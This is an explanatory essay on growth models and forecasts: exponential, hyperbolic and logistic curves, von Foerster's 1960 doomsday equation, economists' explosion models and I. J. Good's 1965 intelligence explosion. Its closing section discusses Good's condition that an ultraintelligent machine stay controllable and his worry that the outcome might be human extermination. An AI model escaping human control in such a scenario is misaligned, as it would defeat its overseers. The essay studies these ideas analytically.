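# Hyper-scaling, exponential growth and the technological singularity: what each claims and how they differ

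## What the three framings claim

Hyper-scaling, exponential growth and the technological singularity are different descriptions of how technology changes, though writers on artificial intelligence often use them interchangeably. Hyper-scaling means increasing inputs such as computing power, data, capital or users very quickly and by very large amounts, in the expectation that results will follow. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so a quantity keeps doubling in the same length of time. The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress beyond human prediction or control.

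Hyper-scaling is a claim about how a model's quality depends on inputs such as computing power. Time is not a variable, so a company can test the claim by training two AI models in the same week, one with ten times the computing power of the other. Exponential growth is a claim about how a quantity increases over time, and it leaves open what causes the increase. The singularity is also a claim about change over time, but it is the claim that past trends and forecasting methods stop working at some date.

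Getting from hyper-scaling to exponential growth takes a further assumption about how much output each unit of input produces. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) work through the possibilities in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They start from three yearly trends: about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, 2.5 times more spending on hardware, and algorithms that need only a third of the computing for the same performance. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". This exponential growth in inputs is compatible with three outcomes. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability rises linearly, by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI,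 growth could outrun any exponential.

Exponentiality is the belief that technology in general, and not just one measured quantity, grows exponentially. It is easy to move from a single trend to this broader belief. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a measured trend, the length of task that AI models complete half the time, which had been doubling about every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. The paper then describes AI systems as "over three times more capable each year", and as roughly 5,000 times more capable by 2030 than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But a system that manages tasks three times as long is not obviously three times as capable.

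Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses chess to show that whether growth is exponential depends on the unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim of exponential growth is incomplete unless it names the quantity and the unit. "Capability" and "intelligence" have no agreed unit.

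### The growth equation

A single equation covers most of the curves in this debate. It gives the speed at which a quantity x grows, as a function of its present size:

dx/dt = a·x^p

Here dx/dt is the increase in x per unit of time, a is a positive constant that sets the pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on the existing amount. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(p−1). The pattern of growth depends mainly on whether that rate falls, stays constant or rises as x increases.

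When p = 1, the growth rate is a and does not depend on size. The result is exponential growth, x = x₀·e^(at), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is ln 2/a, or roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so something growing at 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years. At any finite date, x is still finite.

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity grows. For example, p = 0 gives linear growth, and p = ½ gives growth with the square of time. Growth with any p below 1 eventually falls behind exponential growth.

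With p above 1 the percentage rate rises with size and the doubling times shrink. This is hyperbolic growth. Take p = 2, and suppose the first doubling takes ten years. The growth rate has itself doubled by then, so the next doubling takes five years, the one after that two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 years, and x passes every finite value before year 20. The general solution is

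x(t) = [x₀^(1−p) − a(p−1)t]^(−1/(p−1))

As time passes the bracket shrinks, and x goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, at the date

t∗ = x₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1))

Putting in x₀ = 1, a = 1/20 and p = 2 gives t∗ = 20, as the sum of the doublings did.

Within this family, anything faster than an exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord points out that other kinds of faster-than-exponential growth need not do so. If dx/dt equals x·log(x), growth is doubly exponential. Doubling times keep shrinking, but x stays finite at every date. Ord also gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows as e^(0.05t²), which also stays finite at every date. Shrinking doubling times are therefore much weaker evidence of an approaching singularity than of faster-than-exponential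 growth.

The remaining curve is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which has a ceiling L built in:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L)

While x is small compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential at rate k. As x nears L, the bracket and growth both fall towards zero. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, half the ceiling, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow.

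### Four curves through two points

Suppose a quantity is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 10. A straight line, an exponential, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4 and a hyperbola with p = 2 can all fit both measurements exactly.

| Year | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 4 | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 2.54 | 4 |
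| 20 | 3 | 4 | 3 | infinite |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 3.60 | none |

An extra measurement in year 5 would hardly help distinguish the curves, because the highest and lowest differ there by less than 0.2, which a modest measurement error would hide. Ten years after the last measurement, the forecasts range from 3 to infinity. Even someone who knew that the growth was hyperbolic could not tell from these two measurements when it would reach infinity. A hyperbola with p = 3 through the same two points does so soon after year 13, while one with p = 1.5 takes until year 34.

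*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early measurements of an S-curve, or sigmoid, carry a lot of information about its growth rate but very little about its ceiling or inflection point. Collecting more early data does not always help. The paper constructs a family of S-curves that are perfectly exponential up to half their ceiling, and for those, even infinitely many error-free early measurements would not reveal the ceiling. In practice, fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it was still rising long afterwards. A July 2020 paper predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but a little over a year later the count was at least ten times that. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods,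 notes the same bias towards low ceilings and advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling.

Every exponential probably does turn out to be an S-curve, as critics often object, but that is of little use without knowing when the curve will bend. In AI, for example, the research organisation METR had fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models, and the fit was very close. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 models and found an inflection point that had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They thought the data alone could not rule out either curve.

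The next measurements were higher. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the longest time horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The 95 percent interval for the twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lower end allowed for almost no progress. But no plateau had appeared by November, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This counts against an early ceiling but does not establish that the curve is exponential, since a curve with a later ceiling or a hyperbola would also have produced a rise.

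### What a logarithmic plot shows

A logarithmic plot is the usual way to tell these curves apart by eye. Its vertical axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. The table's linear function flattens, as does the logistic curve, while the hyperbola bends upwards ever more steeply.

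A straight stretch on a logarithmic plot shows that the percentage growth rate was constant over that stretch, but not that it will stay constant. The choice of scale can also affect which curve seems to fit best. METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the time horizons, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for a weak early model as for a strong recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves, so the errors on the newest and strongest models far outweigh the rest. They found a much smaller error for the S-curve when they measured it on that scale, and acknowledged that the comparison was not fair.

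Other plots test for hyperbolic growth. In *The Socio-technological Singularity* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Francis Heylighen plots the inverse of the quantity, 1/x, against time. A hyperbola with p = 2 gives a straight line sloping down, and the quantity becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. In his example, the inverse is 1 in year 0 and 0.5 in year 10, so the line reaches zero in year 20. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) uses a plot that works for any p above 1. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal axis shows the years remaining until a chosen end date. With an end date of 2050, world output since 10,000 BCE lies fairly close to a straight line. The drawback of this method is that the end date has to be chosen before drawing the plot.

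### Mathematical and technological singularities

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a formula gives an infinite or undefined value. The fraction 1/x has one at zero, and a hyperbolic growth curve has one at t∗. The singularity is a property of the formula, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects the real quantity to become infinite. Researchers expect the model to stop fitting before t∗, just as an exponential stops fitting a population that is running out of food. Until it stops fitting, a hyperbola could still describe the growth well for a long time.

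*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports two opposed interpretations of what the date means for the real world, and the equation supports neither over the other. Some authors take an infinite point as a sign that the growth is unsustainable in a finite system and that a slowdown is coming. Others take it as a sign of an approaching transition or technological shift. Many of them work in Big History, a field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as a single story.

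The technological singularity is a claim about the world, and it may or may not come with an infinite point. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) ties the two together by definition: the technological singularity is the moment at which a growth function reaches infinity in finite time, a definition it prefers as the least ambiguous. Common usage has gone the other way. Genewein and colleagues remark in a footnote that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but that people now use the word for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including exponential ones. (Strictly, Ord lists a few other growth laws that reach infinity, such as dx/dt = e^x. Exponential growth is not among them.)

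Economists use more precise terms. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that writers who give a date for the singularity differ on which of these they mean. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, add a milder possibility, in which the growth rate rises once, permanently, to a higher finite level. The Industrial Revolution was a break of this kind, raising world growth from near zero to more than 2 percent a year.

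### Growth laws, causes and consequences

A growth law describes a path without explaining it. Exponential growth needs very little explanation. Roodman, following the 1960 paper on population growth that set a date for "doomsday", notes that if two separate populations each grow at 2 percent a year, so does their total, even if their members never affect one another. Hyperbolic growth requires interaction, because the whole has to grow faster than its parts would on their own. The usual explanation is that people copy inventions, so a larger population has more inventors and everyone can use what any of them invents.

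The same curve can also have different causes. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-curves multiplied together, each taking off as the one before levels off, can look like sustained exponential growth until the last of them flattens. They suggest that this happened in AI, with larger models and more data driving the early growth and training in step-by-step reasoning taking over later. If so, the trend depends on new breakthroughs, and forecasters have more reason to worry about where the next one will come from than they would if a steady process drove the trend.

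Claims about social consequences require a further step. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that raises productivity without limit, but only in some of the tasks an economy needs. Output stays finite because essential tasks that remain hard to improve limit it. Aghion and colleagues also point out that computing had become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not accelerated. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which could go to infinity simply because a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Such a model might still lack abilities that the test does not cover.

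Drastic consequences do not require a singularity. Ord imagines AI that makes AI research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. Progress would never become infinite, and its growth rate might not even rise. But each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

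## The 1960 doomsday equation and the search for a singularity in growth data

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They argued that world population would approach infinity on that date if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) introduced von Foerster as the latest to "cry extinction of the human race", though "with earnest and scholarly equations". The date has now passed. A month before it, about 8.3 billion people were alive (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Economists have since applied the same reasoning to world output, and the most careful of their forecasts gives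 a date still two decades away.

### A growth law based on communication

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot started with a population in which each member has γ offspring a year on average and a yearly risk θ of dying. The population grows at the rate a = γ − θ, which they called its productivity. Constant productivity gives exponential growth. Biologists usually assume that productivity falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. If it falls linearly, growth follows the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

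People, they suggested, are an exception because they communicate. Animals that communicate poorly mostly compete, and one animal's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. Each additional person then strengthens the coalition, so productivity rises with the number of people, N:

a = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants that only the data can supply. Since the population grows by a·N a year,

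dN/dt = a₀·N^(1+1/k)

This is the general growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k, so growth is hyperbolic for any positive k. Putting this p into the general solution, and writing τ = t₀ − t for the years left until the date t₀ at which N becomes infinite, gives

N = K/τ^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

The growth rate is simply k/τ, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves.

### The fit to 24 population estimates

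To find the constants, the authors collected 24 published estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ and ending in the mid-twentieth century. They dropped any estimate that seemed merely to repeat another. A least-squares fit then gave

- t₀ = A.D. 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates deviated from the curve by a root mean square of about 7 percent. The authors had tentatively assumed that productivity depended only weakly on population, but because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population.

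The precise day was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen adds that the printed margin of five and a half years either way never supported such a precise date. The margin runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so the passing of time alone has not yet refuted the formula, but the size of the population has. Even with t₀ at the late end of the margin and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

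The authors defended the forecast by imagining earlier rulers applying the formula to the population evidence of their own day. Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, they wrote, the forecast had to extend only 4 percent beyond the last observation, and they thought it was accurate to about ten years. But that 4 percent is a share of the time since Christ. Over the first 96 percent, the formula takes population from just under 100 million to about 3 billion, and over the last 4 percent it takes it from there to infinity.

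The formula also fails for the distant past. The authors calculated that it puts the first human (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe. They took this in good humour and noted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

Equation 13 of the paper appears to give the population's doubling time as 0.445 of the remaining time τ, but the paper's general formula gives 0.503 with the fitted constants. N doubles when τ shrinks to 2^(−1/k) of its present value, which is 0.497 when k = 0.990. The 0.445 looks like a slip, since going from 60 years left to 30 multiplies N by 1.99. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, which match the general formula.

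### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions. It also includes a plain exponential that starts from 3 billion in 1960 and grows by 2 percent a year, close to the actual rate in the 1960s.

| Year | Years left, τ | Doomsday formula | Exponential, 2% a year | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
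| 1990 | 36.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 1999 | 27.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 26.6 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

For its first three decades, the formula predicted too few people. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-ups printed in *Science*, including James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (July 1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993. Slight differences between population estimates for those years could explain the discrepancy, because the formula's curve crosses them at a shallow angle.

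MacEachern calls the predictions up to then remarkably accurate, and they were as forecasts of total population, but they were not good evidence for a hyperbola. The plain exponential comes closer to the UN estimate in all four years of the table, and anyone could have drawn it in 1960 without a theory of communication. For thirty years the two curves were too close together to tell from the total which was right.

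The growth rate was a much sharper test. According to the formula, it should have been 1.7 percent in 1968, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 2.7 percent in 1990. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) notes that the real rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population got ahead of the formula's prediction because it grew faster than predicted in the 1960s. By 1980 at the latest it was growing more slowly than predicted, but it stayed ahead until the mid-1990s. This may be why accounts disagree about when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) places the visible divergence in the late 1970s and adds that demographers then pushed the equation to the margins of their field.

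Doubling times also depart from von Foerster's curve. In *News just in* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart points out that population went from 2 billion in 1926 to 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, so both doublings took 48 years. On the curve, the second should have taken about half as long as the first.

### Why the growth rate stopped rising

The usual explanation is that people had fewer children. Hart writes that when the paper appeared, women had five children on average and there were 32 births a year per thousand people. The figures are now 2.2 children and 16 births. Cohen, quoted in Gibbs, objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

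That is true of the equation, in which population size alone sets the growth rate, but only half true of the paper. In its last section, the authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it would have to act on fertility. They calculated that it would need to cut the birth rate by about half and reduce the average family to just above two children. Both have since fallen almost exactly that far, but the authors did not foresee how. They expected the mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The fall that Cohen describes came instead from people's own decisions.

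Shortly before the predicted date, the question of how seriously the authors meant the prophecy came up again. *Science* published a Perspective by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits it with recovering the paper's modelling innovation and recording its early successes and final failure, but complains that it misses the joke. Luis Rocha knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him. By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and to persuade people to act before the planet's limits forced change on them. This is a recollection by an admirer, but it fits the paper's last section well. On this reading, the failed forecast does not count against the authors as it would if they had expected infinity,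 though it still counts against anyone who takes a date read off a hyperbola literally.

The fall in the birth rate explains why there are 8 billion people and not 10 or 12 billion, but the formula would have failed even without it. Technology had raised productivity, meaning births minus deaths, largely by reducing deaths through medicine, sanitation and better food, and deaths cannot fall below zero. If the birth rate had stayed at 32 per thousand and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.2 percent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from around the beginning of 1996, so the birth rate would have had to rise without limit to match it. By the end of 2025, the population would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

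The infinity comes partly from treating growth as continuous. In the differential equation, the growth rate depends on the current population at every instant, so infinitely many doublings can fit into the last few years. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* derives the same hyperbola from a model in which existing elements combine to make new ones, and notes that a version with discrete steps would have no singularity. If growth happens in steps of a generation, or even a year, each step adds a finite number of people, so the total is finite at every date.

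### One hyperbola or several

With more data, researchers have also questioned whether population ever followed a single hyperbola. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 by plotting the inverse of population against time. He found roughly exponential growth until 3000 BCE, then a slow acceleration until about 1700. The data follow a curve like von Foerster's only from 1700 to 2000, and that curve reaches infinity in 2030. Around 1700 the number of people added each year quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and large-scale fossil fuel use.

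This is a problem for the 1960 theory. If communication among people were enough to drive the growth, one law should hold across the whole period, and the invention of the steam engine should not have changed its constants. The estimate of how closely Elizabeth I could have predicted the date is also in doubt. Yakovenko's curve for the centuries before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, so a forecaster using it would have missed 2026 by more than a thousand years, not by 110. The two studies use different population estimates and different formulas, and this much disagreement about the same centuries suggests that early data can hardly determine a date.

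The date also depends on the exponent. Yakovenko recalls that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried three singularity years on population data up to 2000. The best exponents were 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit to the population record with doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. A later date combined with a larger exponent produces almost the same curve over the years covered by the data, so a small printed error for t₀ is a poor guide to how far other acceptable fits might move it. The 1960 error of 5.5 years was also calculated on the assumption that the hyperbola is the right kind of curve.

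Yakovenko predicts a peak instead of infinity. He alters the formula so that the inverse of population bends away from zero near 2030, which gives a maximum of 8.23 billion in that year. The population has probably passed this figure already, if DeGeurin's 8.3 billion is right, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank numbers, which are slightly lower than the UN's. Hart cites a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. Yakovenko's curve may have the same weakness as the S-curves that place their turning point close to the last observation. The bend is real, but he had only about twenty years of data after it began, and his formula forces the peak to fall on the date of the singularity it replaces.

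### From population to world output

Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a curve and suggested that coalitions might explain it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model on the usual explanation, shared inventions. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large makes technology advance twice as fast. Kremer also assumed, as Thomas Malthus had argued, that better technology before industrialisation fed more people instead of making each of them richer. Population then keeps pace with technology, and its growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1.

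Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years, where von Foerster had used two thousand. Growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population until a couple of centuries ago. For the modern period, Kremer changed the model so that people above a certain income stop responding to economic gains by having more children. He also compared regions that had been isolated from each other, a test that does not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster, and by 1500 their population densities did rank in the same order as their sizes. The comparison covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it is better evidence for the mechanism than another curve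 that closely fits world population.

Robin Hanson, another economist, interpreted the long record differently in his 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. Roodman credits him with being the first to study economic output rather than population over such a span. Hanson combined three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry, instead of fitting a hyperbola, and found that they described the data well. Each mode grew on the order of a hundred times faster than the one before, and each multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. If the pattern continued, he suggested, a fourth mode might appear within the next century and double the economy in days rather than years. He called the evidence for this weak, and it rests on only two past transitions.

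People would have more warning of a hyperbolic singularity than of a jump between Hanson's growth modes, because hyperbolic growth accelerates continuously. In Hanson's account, growth is steady for centuries and then changes abruptly, so two hundred years of fairly steady industrial growth would be no reason to rule out a jump. Unlike a singularity, a jump leads to a finite growth rate. Viewed over a long period, though, a series of ever-faster exponentials can look very much like a hyperbola.

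Roodman made the most thorough attempt to fit the hyperbola itself to output. His series for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400) and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion. He explains that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so output growth before then is mostly population growth. The good fit over twelve thousand years is therefore not independent of the population curve, and only the last two centuries add much new information.

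Earlier fits had treated history as a smooth curve with errors around it. Roodman used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics that can model how random shocks, such as the Black Death, change the later course of a quantity. In his model the expected growth rate can rise with output, fall with it or stay the same, depending on the constants fitted to the data. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output explodes before 3000 BCE, while in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. In the simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, the median year of explosion is 1527. In those that start from actual output in 2019, it is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for random events and imprecision in the fitted constants, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

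Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but he calculated only a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of avoiding it forever. He does not believe that output will become infinite. In the technical paper, he reports that when a model also lets the economy use up natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite and explosive growth can lead to a collapse. He concludes that an economy whose growth speeds up with its size is unstable, and that the range of possible futures is wide.

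His own check of the model gives a more immediate reason to doubt it. For each date in the series from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the actual figure fell in the range of its predictions. If the model were right, the actual figures should have been spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile, so the industrial take-off was faster than the model predicted from earlier history. The four figures since 1990 all fell at low percentiles, so growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than a hyperbola requires, much as population growth was after 1968.

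*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a straight line to the inverse of world output, using Angus Maddison's historical estimates, and finds a singularity in 1972. World output left the fitted curve around 1955, 17 years before that date, and the singularity did not occur. Plotting the inverse fixes the exponent p at 2, whereas Roodman estimated it from his data. The two dates are 75 years apart because the analyses treat the exponent and random shocks differently and use different data. That gap is much wider than the range Roodman's model gives, which is 16 years either side of its date.

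### Nordhaus's tests and Gordon's objection

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, defined a singularity as a point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. He asked what else should be happening in an economy approaching that point and looked for those signs, rather than extending a curve.

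In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information, in the form of computing and software, can replace conventional inputs such as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1 and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, businesses increase their use of computing relative to labour by more than 10 percent, so its share of their spending rises. As prices keep falling, that share approaches 100 percent, and the economy eventually grows as fast as computing does. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth increasingly depends on the inputs that improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about essential tasks that remain hard to improve.

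*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises six of the tests that follow from the model and can be applied to national statistics. One is that productivity growth should be speeding up, but it has been slowing. Another is that the share of national income going to the owners of capital should be approaching 100 percent as machines replace workers, but workers still receive more than half in most rich countries. Nordhaus had already concluded in the 2015 working paper that the singularity was not near, which according to the Forum post means not before 2100.

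These tests are better at ruling out a singularity that is close than one that is far off. A hyperbola with p = 2 that reaches infinity in 2100 has a growth rate of one divided by the years remaining, or 1 percent in 2000 and 1.25 percent in 2020. Ordinary booms and recessions would hide a change that small. Nordhaus's figures also come from before AI systems did much commercial work, so they cannot show how those systems will affect productivity.

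Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks long-run growth is slowing. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional. Electric light, running water, the internal combustion engine and modern medicine changed nearly every part of daily life, and each could do so only once. Innovation since 1970 has centred on entertainment, communication and information technology, which make up a smaller part of what people need. His evidence is total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. In the United States it grew after 1970 at barely a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970, despite a brief revival around the turn of the century that he attributes to the internet. He expects an ageing population, rising inequality, stalled gains in education and public debt to slow growth in living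 standards further.

If Gordon is right, the long acceleration was a feature of one period, and Roodman's curve is no guide to future growth. Roodman accepts that important ideas may be getting harder to find, but replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open when the next burst will come, and a forecast for 2047 depends on one coming soon. Gordon's evidence is also limited. It comes mainly from the United States, which was already at the technological frontier, while Roodman's series covers the whole world, including China and other poorer countries that were still catching up. Catching up adds to world growth only temporarily.

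When Roodman reissued his analysis in May 2026, the median year was still 2047. He argued that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth. One reason is that the general growth equation gives exponential growth only if p is exactly 1, and any feedback from output to innovation can push p above 1. For most of history that feedback worked through births, as more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Kremer's model and the fall in birth rates both suggest that rising incomes broke this link, which would explain why population and output stopped growing hyperbolically within a few decades of each other. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way an explosion could still happen. Machines that could do research would restore the link, because a richer economy could build more of them without waiting for the population to grow.

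## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, 1965

Roodman considers machines that do research the most plausible route to an economic explosion. The British mathematician Irving John Good had already written about such machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Vernor Vinge later based his technological singularity on the same idea. Unlike von Foerster, who started from a growth law and fitted it to data, Good described a cause of growth and left open whether the result would be hyperbolic, exponential or slower.

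### The paper and its forerunners

Good, born Isidore Jacob Gudak, held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when the paper appeared. Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The paper grew out of two talks, one at a Los Angeles conference in October 1962 and one to the IEEE, an engineering society, in January 1963. In a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good says he finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

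The paper runs to 58 pages in the yearbook *Advances in Computers*, but the intelligence explosion argument takes up only a few sentences. Much of the rest is about the brain. Good thought that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the human brain, human thought or both. He proposed a "subassembly theory" of how the brain stores memories and meanings, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons that are active together start to work as a unit. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He would not guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

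Good had already described the explosion in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

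*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes how Good thought people might bring about an intelligence explosion. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought that machine intelligence probably has no ceiling, but that if it does, specially bred human geniuses would be the main hope of explosive progress.

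Good begins the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The 1962 essay suggests what help he expected. Machines would make major advances in medicine every month and offer useful political advice. An American and a Soviet machine might even decide to join together and so open a route to world government. Machines would also have to help with problems they had caused, including overpopulation and unemployment.

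In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought only that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. No machine had met his definition by 2000. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers lists Good's 1965 forecast alongside later ones by Vinge and others.

### The argument and what it leaves open

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under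 control".

Many people who quote the passage, including Chalmers, stop just before that condition. A fuller quotation appears in an extract on Bookmate, which also notes that Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Readers of the shortened version could conclude that the machine will take over invention on humanity's behalf, but Good made that benefit depend on a control problem he had not solved.

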